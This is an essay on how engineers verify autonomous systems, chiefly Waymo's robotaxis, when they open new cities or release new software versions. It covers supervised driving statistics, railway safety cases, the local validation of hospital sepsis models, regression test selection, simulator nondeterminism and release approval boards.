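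A taxi company can proceed in the same way. To test how its cars respond to a police officer directing traffic in Denver, it might start with simulated officers who contradict the traffic light, then use a real person on a closed track, and then look for junctions where officers are directing traffic, with a supervisor in the car. It also has to choose a pass mark. Requiring the same score as in Phoenix is simple, but the company would then accept any weakness the cars already had there. If the cars pass every new test on the first attempt, the team has probably tested what it already knew, and someone who did not write the tests should look for situations in which the cars fail.

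### Driving with a supervisor

Supervised driving tests the car in the real city while a person in the driver's seat prevents accidents. When that person intervenes, the team then has to simulate what would have happened otherwise, as it does when a safety monitor makes the car brake.

Suppose supervisors drive 20,000 miles and take over 40 times, and the simulations show that two of those cases would have ended in a crash. That is 100 crashes per million miles, about 25 times the human rate of 4.06 in the independent study of Waymo's record. Two events give only a rough estimate, but the 95% interval runs from about 12 to 361, so chance does not explain the gap and the car is not ready. Zero simulated crashes in 20,000 miles would be much weaker evidence that the car is ready, because its true rate could still be as high as 150 per million.

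The company also decides when supervisors should step in. Early takeovers are safer, but they leave more of the system's behavior to be tested in simulation. If two supervisors on the same routes take over at very different rates, the rates partly reflect differences between the supervisors. A falling takeover rate is also misleading if the routes have become easier. If takeovers cluster at one junction, the list of differences probably omits something about that junction.

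### Driving without one

Waymo's three openings of September 2026 followed this order, and most of the dates are public. On 8 July, Metzger (2026) wrote in *No-mo drivers* that driverless rides in Denver were weeks away, ten months after the company arrived there. The same day, Waymo's *From the road* (2026) announced that cars in Denver, San Diego, Tampa and Las Vegas would soon drive without a specialist behind the wheel, at first only for employees. San Diego also needed one last permit, which Aere (2026) reported on 21 August in *Like it or not, Waymo is ready to fully launch*.

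| | Denver | San Diego | Tampa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival or announcement | September 2025 | November 2025 | November 2025 |
| Notice that supervisors would soon leave the cars | 8 July 2026 | 8 July 2026 | 8 July 2026 |
| First public riders | 1 September 2026 | 1 September 2026 | 1 September 2026 |
| Open to anyone with the app | Not among the cities opened on 14 October | 14 October 2026 | 14 October 2026 |

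The Denver service began with "dozens" of cars on 60 square miles, excluding the airport, according to *Waymo will offer public rides in Denver starting Tuesday* (Prentzel, 2026). Leaving out the airport made the site smaller and avoided the separate tests that the airport's crowded kerbs and own traffic rules would need.

The employee-only period lasted at most 55 days. If 50 cars each drove 150 miles a day throughout, they covered about 410,000 miles. Human drivers would have averaged 0.3 reported injuries over that distance, so even a fleet twice as dangerous would have had a 53% chance of causing none. A fleet ten times as dangerous would have had a 4% chance. This much driving can therefore reveal a severe safety problem at the new site, but not a moderate one.

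Driving without supervisors is more useful for checking how well the company handles everything else they had been doing. Someone else must now rescue a stuck car, and a police officer may walk up to a car with nobody in the driver's seat. Useful warnings at this step are events common enough to count within weeks, such as requests for remote help, minutes spent blocking a lane, or calls from the fire department. If these are more frequent than they were when service began in earlier cities, the company should put supervisors back before it investigates.

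Denver's driverless trial took place in summer. The ten months before it included a winter, but with specialists in the cars. Although the new Ojai cars have better sensor cleaning for snow, the first heavy snow without supervisors is effectively another new site, and the careful choice would be to repeat the supervised step for it.

### How much local work a general driver needs

Waymo says it has built a "generalizable Driver", a single system that can drive in any city with modest local adjustment, and a standard procedure for opening new cities. Awan (2025), in *Waymo brings fully autonomous driving to five more US cities*, adds that the company finds fewer local differences with each new city. The pace of its openings supports this, because Waymo could hardly have expanded so quickly if it had to rebuild its software for each city. Waymo's *Ready to Ride* (2026) announced four cities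 on one day in February, bringing the total to ten, and by September there were 14.

Critics reply that growth itself creates unexpected problems. The Next Web's *Robotaxis are scaling faster than they can fix the problems* quotes a Carnegie Mellon expert as saying "the more they scale, the more edge cases they'll find", and reports that NHTSA found a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with first responders. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes cars that keep meeting situations they are not prepared to handle. Maxwell (2026), in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*, summarises a CNN investigation that found disrupted emergency responses and close calls with pedestrians and cyclists.

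Both sides could be right. If surprises per million miles halve while the fleet's mileage triples, the company has improved, but the public still sees 50% more surprises. Comparing the rate per mile in new cities with the rate in old ones is therefore a better test of whether the driver generalises than counting the total.

Few of the incidents look specific to one site. Several cars drove into flooded roads. Quartz reported that over the Fourth of July weekend, a group of cars in San Francisco, one of Waymo's oldest markets, sat in a traffic jam until their batteries ran out. In November the company issued a recall over closed freeway lanes and junctions where people direct traffic by hand, after one car tried to pass a rolling police roadblock, a case Hogan describes in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. Police direct traffic everywhere, so the cars had this weakness in both Phoenix and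 Denver, and a list of differences between the two cities would leave it out.

The claim that little about driving is local seems plausible. But if every city uses the same automated driver, they all share its faults, and a new city may simply be where someone notices one. The evidence Waymo offers new cities also comes mostly from elsewhere. Its launch announcement for Denver, San Diego and Tampa cites 94% fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries than human drivers, but about nine-tenths of the miles in its published record come from Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area. Separate crash rates for the first six months in each new city would be a much better test of the claim.

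### Generic and specific safety cases on the railway

Railway signalling engineers have a settled way of separating general evidence from local evidence. The European standard EN 50129 provides for three kinds of safety case. Take an interlocking, the equipment that stops signallers from setting conflicting routes for two trains:

- The generic product case covers the supplier's computer and its basic software, wherever a railway might install them.
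- The generic application case covers the use of that computer for a class of jobs, such as main-line stations under one country's signalling rules.
- The specific application case covers one station, with its own track plan and signals. One part of it deals with the design for that station and another with the equipment as installed.

The supplier argues the generic cases once and reuses them at hundreds of stations. A list of application conditions makes this safe. These conditions must be true at the site for the generic argument to hold. For example, the supplier may have assumed that the equipment room stays below 40°C, or that staff test a backup circuit once a year. The engineers at each station must show that they meet every condition or pass it on to someone who will. A condition with no named owner is a sign that the local case has failed, even if all the equipment works.

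Such a list would have been useful for the inertial unit on Ariane 5. If the unit's suppliers had recorded that the horizontal bias must fit into 16 bits during alignment, the Ariane 5 project could have checked this specific requirement against its own flight path.

A taxi company could divide its safety case in the same way, with one case for the driving system, one for American cities without regular snow, and a short one for Tampa. The conditions would be difficult to write, however. Railway engineers can state what they rely on because the railway controls its track and decides who may enter. No one controls a city to that degree, and what a learned driver relies on can't be fully stated. The division still helps, because the company has to say which claims it has checked in Tampa and which it has carried over.

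### Commissioning driverless trucks

Factories and warehouses are in between, since their owners control the building but people walk around in it. Under ISO 3691-4, the international safety standard for driverless industrial trucks such as robot forklifts, the manufacturer verifies the truck, including its ability to detect standard test objects. One of these is a thin upright cylinder that stands in for a person's leg. Someone must then commission the whole installation in the building where it will work.

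Commissioning includes dividing the floor into zones. Where people may walk beside a truck's path, the standard specifies at least half a metre of free space on each side, so that the truck can't crush anyone against a wall. A narrower stretch becomes a hazard zone, with warnings and tighter limits on the truck. Other areas are open only to authorised people or closed off altogether. The installer can change the site to suit the vehicle, which is seldom possible in a city.

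The installer also has to check the truck's stopping distance on the actual floor, with actual loads. Suppose a truck travels at 1.5 metres per second, reacts in 0.2 seconds and scans 1.4 metres ahead. On dry concrete it brakes at 1.5 metres per second squared and stops in 1.05 metres. On a damp painted floor it might brake at only 0.7 metres per second squared. It would then need 1.9 metres to stop and would hit an obstacle it detected 1.4 metres ahead. The same truck with the same software can therefore pass in one building and fail in another. If the owner later paints the floor or moves a rack into the half-metre clearance, the earlier result no longer applies to the installation.

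### What hospitals found when they tested locally

Medicine has some of the best measurements of how much a change of site can matter, because hospitals see thousands of patients and eventually learn what was wrong with most of them. The best-known case is a model that repeatedly scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, which supplies hospitals with patient-record software, developed the model on 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems and sold it. Hundreds of hospitals used it.

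In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's health system in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of these stays. Their main measure was the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63.

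At the alert level the hospital used, the model flagged 6,971 stays, or 18% of all stays. Only 843 of those patients had sepsis, so a doctor would have had to check about eight flagged patients to find one case. The model missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, two-thirds of all cases.

Epic had also defined sepsis differently, so the drop from its figures can't be attributed to the site alone. Lyons, Hofford and colleagues (2023) later avoided this problem by applying one definition in nine hospitals of a single network, and the AUC still ranged from about 0.55 to 0.73. Even under the same management, one hospital's result would have been a poor guide to another's.

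Researchers usually respond to such findings by asking for external validation, a test at a hospital other than the developer's. Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) argued in *External Validation of AI Models in Health Should Be Replaced with Recurring Local Validation* that this is the wrong standard, because success at a second hospital is weak evidence of success at a third, and because patients, equipment and treatment change over time. They proposed that each hospital test a model on its own patients before use and repeat the test for as long as it uses the model.

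A hospital can verify a model at a new site more easily than a taxi company can. It can run the model silently, recording scores that no doctor sees, and then compare them with what happened to the patients. Nobody intervenes in response to the scores, so the hospital doesn't have to work out what would have happened without an intervention. Small hospitals, though, have trouble collecting enough cases. Measuring the share of sepsis cases a model catches to within five percentage points takes about 340 cases if the true share is 33%. At Michigan's rate of sepsis, that means about 5,100 stays. Michigan had that many in six weeks, but a hospital with 300 stays a month would need 17 months, and the model or the patients might well change in that time.

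Current practice partly matches the proposal. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals. About 65% used predictive models. Of those, 61% had checked a model's accuracy on data from their own health system, and 44% had checked for bias. In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, including how to detect a decline.

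In 2022 the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled its sepsis model and now advised hospitals to train it on their own patients before using it. Local training may well improve accuracy, but it also gives each hospital a slightly different model. Results from other hospitals are then weaker evidence of how the model will perform locally, which makes local validation more necessary.

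### Sites that an opponent can change

A military system has an opponent who studies it and changes the conditions on purpose, whereas Denver's weather doesn't change in response to a driverless car. For the military system, even a large sample of past conditions from the same place may not represent the next day.

Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) describes how engineers working for DARPA, the US military's research agency, spent six days improving a robot's ability to detect people by having Marines walk around it. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach the robot without being detected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed as a fir tree. The place, the robot and the people were the same, and only the Marines' aim had changed.

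The same thing has happened on a larger scale in war. Excalibur is an artillery shell that steers by satellite navigation. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told Congress in 2024 that it hit its targets 70% of the time when Ukraine first used it, but only 6% of the time six weeks later, after Russian forces had adapted their jamming. Excalibur is guided rather than autonomous, but an autonomous weapon that relies on the same signals has the same weakness.

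An opponent also changes how the team should weight its test results. Suppose a drone fails to recognise 0.6% of vehicles in ordinary conditions and 80% of vehicles under a certain kind of netting, and the netting covers one vehicle in 200 during the tests. The overall failure rate is about 1%, which may look acceptable. An opponent who discovers the weakness will put netting on every vehicle, raising the failure rate to 80%. In a city, the team can weight each condition by how often it occurs, but against an opponent it has to assume that the worst condition the opponent can find and afford will become the usual one.

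Trials at the front don't remove the problem, because the opponent can hold back a countermeasure until it matters. Any statistical argument that applies the system's earlier record to the new site must assume that conditions there are no worse than the old ones, and an assessor can't easily defend that assumption.

Testers can still hire people to play the enemy, give them time and freedom to choose their methods, and record how much effort each successful trick took. Directive 3000.09 calls for performance against adaptive adversaries for this reason. The results set a lower limit on the system's weaknesses, because a real enemy has more people and a stronger motive. They also go out of date quickly, so the team needs to be able to repeat the exercise within weeks.

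Engineers can give firmer assurance about limits that hold whatever the opponent does. A timer that disarms a weapon after 20 minutes works the same way whether or not the opponent has found a new disguise. A rule that keeps the weapon inside a marked area gives less assurance if the weapon finds its position by satellite, because an opponent who can feed it false signals can cause it to leave the area.

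## Verifying a new version of the software

When the software changes but the city stays the same, a team can do most of the checking on computers, because it already has recordings of the city and the old version's results. The usual order is to freeze the exact version, rerun the old tests, replay recorded drives, simulate, test on a track, and finally drive with a supervisor. The cheaper steps come first so that most faults turn up before the expensive ones. Each fix creates a new version, which goes through the steps again, although change impact analysis may show that some tests don't need repeating.

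### Freezing the version

Two cars with the same driving code can behave differently if their maps, network weights or camera calibrations differ. The team therefore records all of these, along with the versions of the code, the simulator and the tests. Engineers call this record a baseline. *Lifecycle Management of Automotive Safety-Critical Over the Air Updates* (Guissouma, Hohl and colleagues, 2022) reports that carmakers usually release software every three months during development and every six months once a car is in production.

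If engineers change the software during testing, the final report will mix results from different versions. For example, if an engineer corrects one bad setting in the second week of a three-week test, the first week's results will come from a version that won't be used to carry passengers.

Private cars are harder to keep on a fixed software version because their owners can decline updates. Ten optional updates allow 2^10, or 1,024, software combinations on each model of car. A taxi company owns its cars and can keep them all on one or two versions.

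### Choosing which tests to rerun

Regression tests check whether the new version still does what the old one did. Developers often have too many to run after every small edit, so they select some. *ICST Tool Competition 2025* (2025), which describes a contest in testing self-driving software, calls this selection an open research problem.

Developers can select tests according to which code changed. A tool records which functions each test runs, and after an edit it picks the tests that run an edited function. This works well for ordinary code but hardly at all for a retrained pedestrian detector, since nearly every driving test uses the detector. Developers can also start with tests that failed recently, which takes little effort but tends to find old faults rather than new ones. Or they can select by risk, running the tests where a failure would do most harm or where the old version passed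 by the smallest margin.

In *Safety Analysis of CPSs Over-the-air Updates*, Bombarda, Carminati and colleagues (2026) measured what testers can miss if they select tests that the earlier version only narrowly passed. They simulated seven vehicles with adaptive cruise control and lane keeping on 22 stretches of road, running 224 tests in 59 hours. A car failed if it came within 20 metres of the vehicle ahead or strayed more than a metre from the centre of its lane. Before the updates, the cars passed every test.

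Their method ranks tests by the margin before the update, smallest first, so a test in which the gap shrank to 21 metres comes before one in which it never fell below 45 metres. When several vehicles behave alike, it runs only one of them. Across five updates, selection saved up to about 3.3 hours on average and found 78.8% of the tests that revealed a failure. For some updates, it saved about four hours and found 95.6%.

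Saving 3.3 hours does not justify missing a fifth of the failing tests when a version is about to carry passengers. Simulations can also run in parallel, so 56 computers could finish all 224 tests in about an hour. Ranking the tests is useful even if the team runs all of them, because it sees failures sooner. Bombarda and colleagues found that their method works best for small updates, after which the same tests are still the hard ones.

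A reasonable compromise is to run selected tests during daily development and the full set on the frozen version. If the full set is too large to run even then, the team can estimate how many failures it is missing by running a random sample of the skipped tests. If all 300 tests in a sample pass, the team can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the skipped tests would fail. With 10,000 skipped tests, almost 100 could still fail.

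### Replaying recorded drives

In log replay, the team feeds sensor data from an earlier drive to the new software. This is an excellent test of perception because the detector's output has no effect on the recorded pictures. Engineers can run the old and new detectors on the same million pictures and look at every picture where the detectors' results differ.

Replay is less reliable for testing driving decisions, because the recording shows what happened around a car that the old version drove. Suppose the old version slowed gently, at 1 metre per second squared, while another car followed steadily 12 metres behind. At the same point the new version brakes at 4 metres per second squared. After t seconds it is

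½ × (4 − 1) × t² = 1.5t² metres

behind the old car's recorded position. After two seconds the difference is 6 metres, so the recorded pictures no longer show what the new car would see. After about 2.8 seconds it is 12 metres, and the recorded follower drives straight into the new car. A real driver would probably have seen the brake lights and slowed down.

Replay can also miss a crash that the new version would cause. If a pedestrian jumped back because the old version came too close, the recorded pedestrian will still jump back, even if the new version approaches in a way that would have given no warning.

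Reactive simulation is meant to fix this. The simulator starts from the recording, but once the new car departs from the old car's path, modeled drivers and pedestrians replace the recorded ones and respond to the new car. The simulator also has to generate sensor data for the new viewpoint. Testers can then check whether hard braking causes a crash behind the car. Liu and colleagues count preventing such secondary crashes as part of safe driving.

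The result then depends on how closely the simulated drivers match real ones. If they brake faster than real people, a version that stops too abruptly will look safe. The team can check for this by running the old version in the reactive simulator and comparing the result with its record on the road. If following drivers had to brake hard behind it 30 times per 10,000 miles in reality but only 10 times in simulation, the simulation makes the software look safer than it is.

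### Simulators that disagree with themselves

The same software may produce different results when run twice in the same scenario. In *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin ran each of 220 scenarios ten times in CARLA, a widely used open-source simulator. The number or type of safety violations varied between runs in 96 scenarios (43.6%). In one scenario, another car sometimes cut in ahead of the test car and caused a severe crash, and sometimes stayed behind it and caused a milder one. In MetaDrive, a simpler simulator with a different driving program, only 3 of 1,000 scenarios varied.

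Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, used five combinations of simulator, driving program and test design. For the worst-affected requirement in each combination, the share of tests that both passed and failed over ten runs ranged from 1%, for lane keeping on an empty single-lane road, to 74%.

Some of the variation between runs comes from the simulator. Osikowicz and colleagues found that runs in CARLA usually diverged while the simulator was setting up the scene. They also suspect rounding errors and tasks that finish in a different order each time. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) links the variation in CARLA to collisions and to the load on the computer.

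The system under test can also cause results to vary between runs. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) gives the examples of a lift dispatcher that searches partly at random and a small rover whose neural network varies in how long it takes to run. This variation will also occur in real use, so removing it would make the test less realistic.

Discarding unstable tests therefore seems unwise. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) discarded the 1% to 5% of its tests that were unstable. But when Amini and colleagues watched the reruns of 40 unstable tests, they found only one that broke the laws of physics. Many of the others showed things that could happen on a road, such as a car hitting another vehicle in some runs and missing it in others. An unstable test may well be one in which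 the car only just avoids a crash.

The alternative is to repeat each test. Ten runs have a 95% chance of catching a failure that occurs in 26% of runs, and 29 runs have the same chance of catching one that occurs in 10%. Amini and colleagues ran 1,000 random tests of a driving program called Pylot. They found 19 failures to keep a safe distance from other vehicles when they ran each test once, and 66 when they ran each test ten times and kept the worst result.

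Osikowicz and colleagues recommend checking a simulator before use with at least 30 scenarios, each run at least ten times. At five minutes a run, the minimum check takes 25 hours. This check shows how unstable the simulator is, but comparing two versions of the software takes more runs. If the old version fails a scenario in two runs out of ten and the new one fails it in five out of ten, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 35% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 20% to 50%, the team needs about 40 runs of each version. The team can do that many runs for the few dozen scenarios that look worse, but not for 10,000.

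A team can also run each test in two simulators. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) proposes prioritizing tests on which the simulators agree, since those results are probably more reliable. Both simulators can still be wrong in the same way, for example if both give wet roads too much grip.

### Comparing two versions case by case

Suppose a team runs 10,000 scenarios on both versions. The old version fails 50 and the new one 40, which looks like a 20% improvement. The case-by-case results are less reassuring:

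| | New version passes | New version fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 9,925 | 25 | 9,950 |
| Old version fails | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| Total | 9,960 | 40 | 10,000 |

The new version fixed 35 failures and introduced 25 negative flips, which are cases that the old version handled correctly and the new one gets wrong. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines the negative flip rate as the share of all cases that are negative flips, here 25 in 10,000, or 0.25%. More than half of the new version's failures are new to passengers.

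McNemar's test shows how strong the evidence of an improvement is. It uses only the 60 scenarios whose result changed, because the other 9,940 don't favour either version. If neither version were better overall, each change would be equally likely to go either way. The test statistic is

(35 − 25)² / (35 + 25) = 100 / 60 ≈ 1.67

which gives a p-value of about 0.2. In other words, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in five. If the new version had instead fixed ten failures and introduced none, the totals would still be 50 and 40, but the statistic would be 10 and the p-value about 0.002.

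An unstable simulator makes some scenarios change their result even when the software is the same, so the team should first run the old version twice and compare the results. If 30 scenarios change their result between those two runs, up to about half of the 60 changes between the old and new versions may be noise.

The test also gives every flip the same weight. If the 35 fixes all prevented scraped kerbs and the 25 new failures were all collisions with cyclists, the new version would be worse. Engineers therefore need to examine each of the 25 new failures, rerun it several times, and work out how often such situations occur on the road before anyone decides on the release.

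### Why retraining causes flips

Training usually adjusts a network to reduce its average error. A new error on a case that used to work raises that average no more than a repeated error on a case that never worked, so a change that fixes 35 cases and breaks 25 others counts as an improvement. Many networks also have nearly the same average error but fail on different cases. If two versions are each wrong on 2% of pictures, the negative flip rate could be anything from zero, when they fail on the same pictures, to 2%, when they share no errors.

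*Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes how this can happen even when developers keep the same training data and change only the network's design. Resistance to deliberately altered inputs can get worse in the same way. Flips can also occur when a model is trained on additional examples, and *Targeting Negative Flips in Active Learning using Validation Sets* (2024) measures them in this case. Engineers can't find all the flips by checking borderline cases because, according to *ELODI* (2022), they include mistakes that the new model makes with high confidence.

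Developers can reduce negative flips by giving extra weight during training to the examples the old model got right. They can also combine several networks, whose individual quirks partly cancel out. Running several networks in a car takes more computing power, so the ELODI method trains a single network to imitate the combination, with the aim of reducing both negative flips and total errors.

These methods are limited because the surest way to avoid flips is to keep the old model, which also keeps its errors. Researchers developed them for classifiers, where each input has one right answer. Fewer flips in a pedestrian detector should mean fewer in driving scenarios, but the pattern of missed detections also affects the outcome, so the team still has to run the scenarios.

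### Waymo's collision avoidance testing

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes one part of how Waymo assesses a software version before it drives without a human. The tests cover emergencies that somebody else starts, such as another driver running a red light. For its service in San Francisco and central Phoenix, Waymo used more than 13,000 scenarios, divided into 35 groups by the type of conflict and the other road user involved.

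Each operational design domain has its own set of scenarios. Waymo began with scenarios from its service in suburban Chandler, Arizona, removed those that no longer applied, such as those with roundabouts, and added others. Crowds of more than 20 pedestrians were 50 times as common in San Francisco, so staff created scenarios in which someone breaks out of a crowd into the car's path. They then reviewed 419 simulated collisions from supervised driving on the road and found that the specialists' set had missed 106 of those situations, or 25%.

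Waymo runs the candidate version through all the scenarios in simulation, mostly with sensor data it recorded on a test track. The benchmark is a model of a sober driver who always watches the conflict, which no real driver does. The model also has an unfair advantage, because Waymo simulates it braking, swerving left and swerving right, and counts only the best result. In reconstructions of fatal crashes, a driver like this would have prevented 84% of the serious-injury risk when someone else started the conflict.

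To pass, the new version must do at least as well as the model in every group of scenarios, both on collisions and on collisions likely to cause serious injury. It doesn't have to match the model in every individual scenario. Waymo assumes quicker reactions for the model in the groups with pedestrians and cyclists, which makes those groups harder to pass.

Before each start of driverless operation, Waymo also reproduces about 70 scenarios on a track, using soft dummies and the same software. The simulation must produce at least as many collisions as the track. In most runs, the simulated car must also be level with or ahead of the real one, meaning it has slowed no sooner. Meeting these criteria is good evidence that the simulator doesn't overstate the car's safety. It is weaker evidence that the simulator ranks two software versions correctly, because a simulator that understates the safety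 of both could still rank them wrongly.

In published tests, results from Waymo's simulator vary much less between runs than CARLA's. Over about ten runs of the same software, 95% of the changes in a scenario group's score were within 1.5% of the group's scenarios for collisions and 0.6% for serious injuries. An average group has about 370 scenarios, so 1.5% is five or six scenarios. These figures are for group totals, in which scenarios whose results change in opposite directions cancel out.

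The same is true of the pass rule, since a version that fixes 20 scenarios in a group and breaks 20 others gets the same score as before. Waymo does compare each candidate with the previous release. In an example from Kusano and colleagues, one group of scenarios with pedestrians got worse but still met the pass rule. The old version had braked lightly and passed close to the pedestrian, while the new one braked earlier and harder, which led to more simulated contacts. Waymo judged the new behaviour more cautious and did no further testing.

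That judgement is plausible, but the collision score leaves out impacts to the rear of the car, and the method doesn't estimate the risk that a sudden stop creates for other traffic. Harder braking might cause these crashes. Waymo has other methods that may cover them, including simulations that rerun large amounts of recorded driving on new software. A team with only this test would need to add one that covers the traffic behind the car.

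Kusano and colleagues prefer a fixed set of scenarios because a set that changes with each version would make releases hard to compare. However, developers may gradually tune the software to a fixed set. Hiding some scenarios from them would help detect this.

### On the track and on the road

Simulators depend on measurements from real cars. Waymo's, for example, assigns each part of the software a running time from the slow end of those recorded by cars in the field. A new version has no field record, so if a larger network takes longer to run, engineers have to measure the delay on the real computer, preferably when it is hot and under heavy load. They can also use the test track to check braking and steering, and to repeat the simulated near misses with dummies.

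The team then drives the new version on public roads with supervisors. For a fair comparison, half the cars can run the old version on the same routes at the same hours. If each version drives 10,000 miles, a difference between 20 takeovers with the old version and 30 with the new could easily be due to chance (p is about 0.16). If each drives twice as far, 40 takeovers with the old version and 60 with the new would be stronger evidence of a real difference.

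The new version can also run in cars that the old version is driving, without controlling them. This is cheap and safe, but like log replay, it tests the new version only in situations that the old version gets into.

### Reusing a proof

Formal verification can prove that a neural network answers correctly for every input in a given range. For instance, it might show that the network will still read a picture of a 7 as a 7 if each pixel changes only slightly. Such proofs are slow, and engineers usually start again after every update. Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) reuse part of the old proof in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*.

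The verifier checks networks whose units pass on a positive input and turn a negative one into zero. It calculates limits on the network's output that are certain to hold but may be too wide to settle the question. If they are too wide, it narrows them by picking a unit and splitting the problem into two cases, one where the unit's input is negative and one where it isn't. It repeats this until it has settled every case or found a real counterexample, producing a tree of cases.

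If an update changes the weights only a little, the same division into cases usually works for the new network. The tool IVAN therefore starts from the old tree of cases, leaves out splits that didn't help, and recalculates the limits for the new weights. In a small worked example, this takes three calculations instead of nine. The new proof is as sound as one from scratch because IVAN reuses only the division into cases, not the old limits.

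On networks that classify small pictures of digits or objects, IVAN was 2.4 times as fast on average. On ACAS-XU, a set of small networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft, it was 3.8 times as fast. In the best case, the time fell from 76 seconds to under 2, a 43-fold gain. Very easy proofs became slightly slower.

The updates in these tests only rounded the weights to fewer digits. When the researchers instead changed every weight at random by up to 2%, the speedup was 1.3 to 2 times. At 10%, IVAN was slower than verifying from scratch on four of the five networks. They argue that even the 2% change is larger overall than typical fine-tuning, so IVAN may still speed up verification after modest retraining. But the old tree refers to particular units, so it can't be reused if the new network has a different structure, as the enlarged pedestrian detector did. The images were also at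 most 32 pixels square, whereas a car's camera produces millions of pixels, so a two- or fourfold speedup doesn't make it feasible to verify a whole driving network.

*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes a related way to save time when checking a series of similar questions about one network. The verifier stores combinations of unit states that it has shown to be impossible and skips them in later questions. This made it up to 1.9 times as fast, but it only helps with questions about the same version of the network.

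For conventional modules, engineers can reuse proofs through contracts. A contract lists what a module requires from the rest of the system and what it guarantees in return. For example, a braking module might require obstacle data less than 100 milliseconds old and guarantee that braking begins within 200 milliseconds. If a new version's contract has no stricter requirements and no weaker guarantees, the proof for the whole car still holds, and engineers only have to verify that the module meets its contract. Guissouma and colleagues tested this approach on three updates to an adaptive cruise control, using a laboratory mock-up of a car's electronics. Checking the pedestrian detector against a contract limit of 40 milliseconds per picture would have revealed the extra 15 milliseconds at once, but only if someone had thought to include that limit.

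## Approving the release and widening it in stages

At the end of testing, a company has thousands of results, some better than the old version's and some worse. For example, the new version may avoid more collisions but get stuck more often. Somebody has to decide whether it may carry passengers and, if so, in how many cars and in which cities.

### Waymo's twelve criteria

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes the twelve criteria Waymo uses to decide whether to approve a release. The car industry defines safety as "absence of unreasonable risk", meaning that the residual risk is low enough for society to accept. According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy*, the company applies this review to new areas, new vehicles and software updates that affect safety.

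| Group | Criterion | What Waymo assesses | What depends on the place or fleet size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | System safety | Whether the team has found and reduced hazards from faults, design gaps and foreseeable misuse | Which analyses to run |
| Engineering | Cybersecurity | How easily an attacker could get in, and the likely damage | Nothing stated |
| Engineering | Verification and validation | Whether each requirement has passed its checks, and the risk from those that haven't | Which requirements apply |
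| Driving | Collision avoidance | Emergencies that others start, against a model of an attentive driver | The set of scenarios |
| Driving | Predicted collision risk | Collisions per million miles by severity, against human drivers and earlier releases | The human benchmark, the fleet's mileage |
| Driving | Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and stranded cars | The target rates |
| Driving | Rules of the road | Obedience to traffic law | The law |
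| Driving | Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists | The targets |
| Driving | High severity | Situations likely to cause serious injury, and how often new ones turn up | Which behaviours to require |
| Known problems | Conservative severity estimates | Software bugs, rated by the worst plausible harm | The ratings |
| Known problems | Risk management | Gaps between intended and expected behaviour, and whether staff resolve them on time | The ratings |
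| Known problems | Field safety | Hazards that come to light in service | Nothing stated |

A car that stops for two minutes delays a few drivers on a quiet street in Phoenix but a trainload of people on the trolley tracks in San Diego, so the same behaviour may need a stricter target in San Diego. Fleet size matters too. If cars get stranded once every 50,000 miles, a fleet that drives 10,000 miles a day has a stranded car every five days, while one that drives 100,000 has two a day.

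Older evidence affects the release decision mainly through the predicted collision rate. To predict this rate, Waymo combines real collisions with simulated outcomes of near misses, and some of this data comes from earlier software versions that it still considers relevant. Favarò and colleagues acknowledge that confidence in the prediction depends on the kind of data used.

Four of the criteria (system safety, verification and validation, risk management and field safety) mostly measure whether staff have done the work properly. A team could complete every hazard analysis on time and still have a car that drives badly, so the six driving criteria are also needed.

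### Who decides

Each assessment method has an owner, a specialist who writes a report on the candidate version. A steering committee of senior technical and management staff reads the reports and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board then approves or refuses the release. The board brings together executives from the safety, engineering and product teams, according to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020). The board also approves the targets before each evaluation, which makes it harder to lower a target after a bad result.

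Favarò and colleagues write that nobody can yet combine the risks from so many sources into one figure, so the board uses judgement to weigh the twelve results. One failed indicator seldom decides the outcome, although a single event has blocked a whole deployment in the past. The board can also let a good result outweigh a bad one. If a version cut collisions by 5% but blocked fire engines twice as often, two boards with the same reports could reasonably disagree.

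The board also attaches conditions to its approval. It can exclude driving in dense fog, set a timetable for widening the release, cap the fleet's mileage and divide the miles among cities. Suppose the predicted rate is one serious crash per 20 million miles, but the true rate could be five times as high. A cap of 2 million miles would keep the expected number of serious crashes to 0.5 even at the higher rate.

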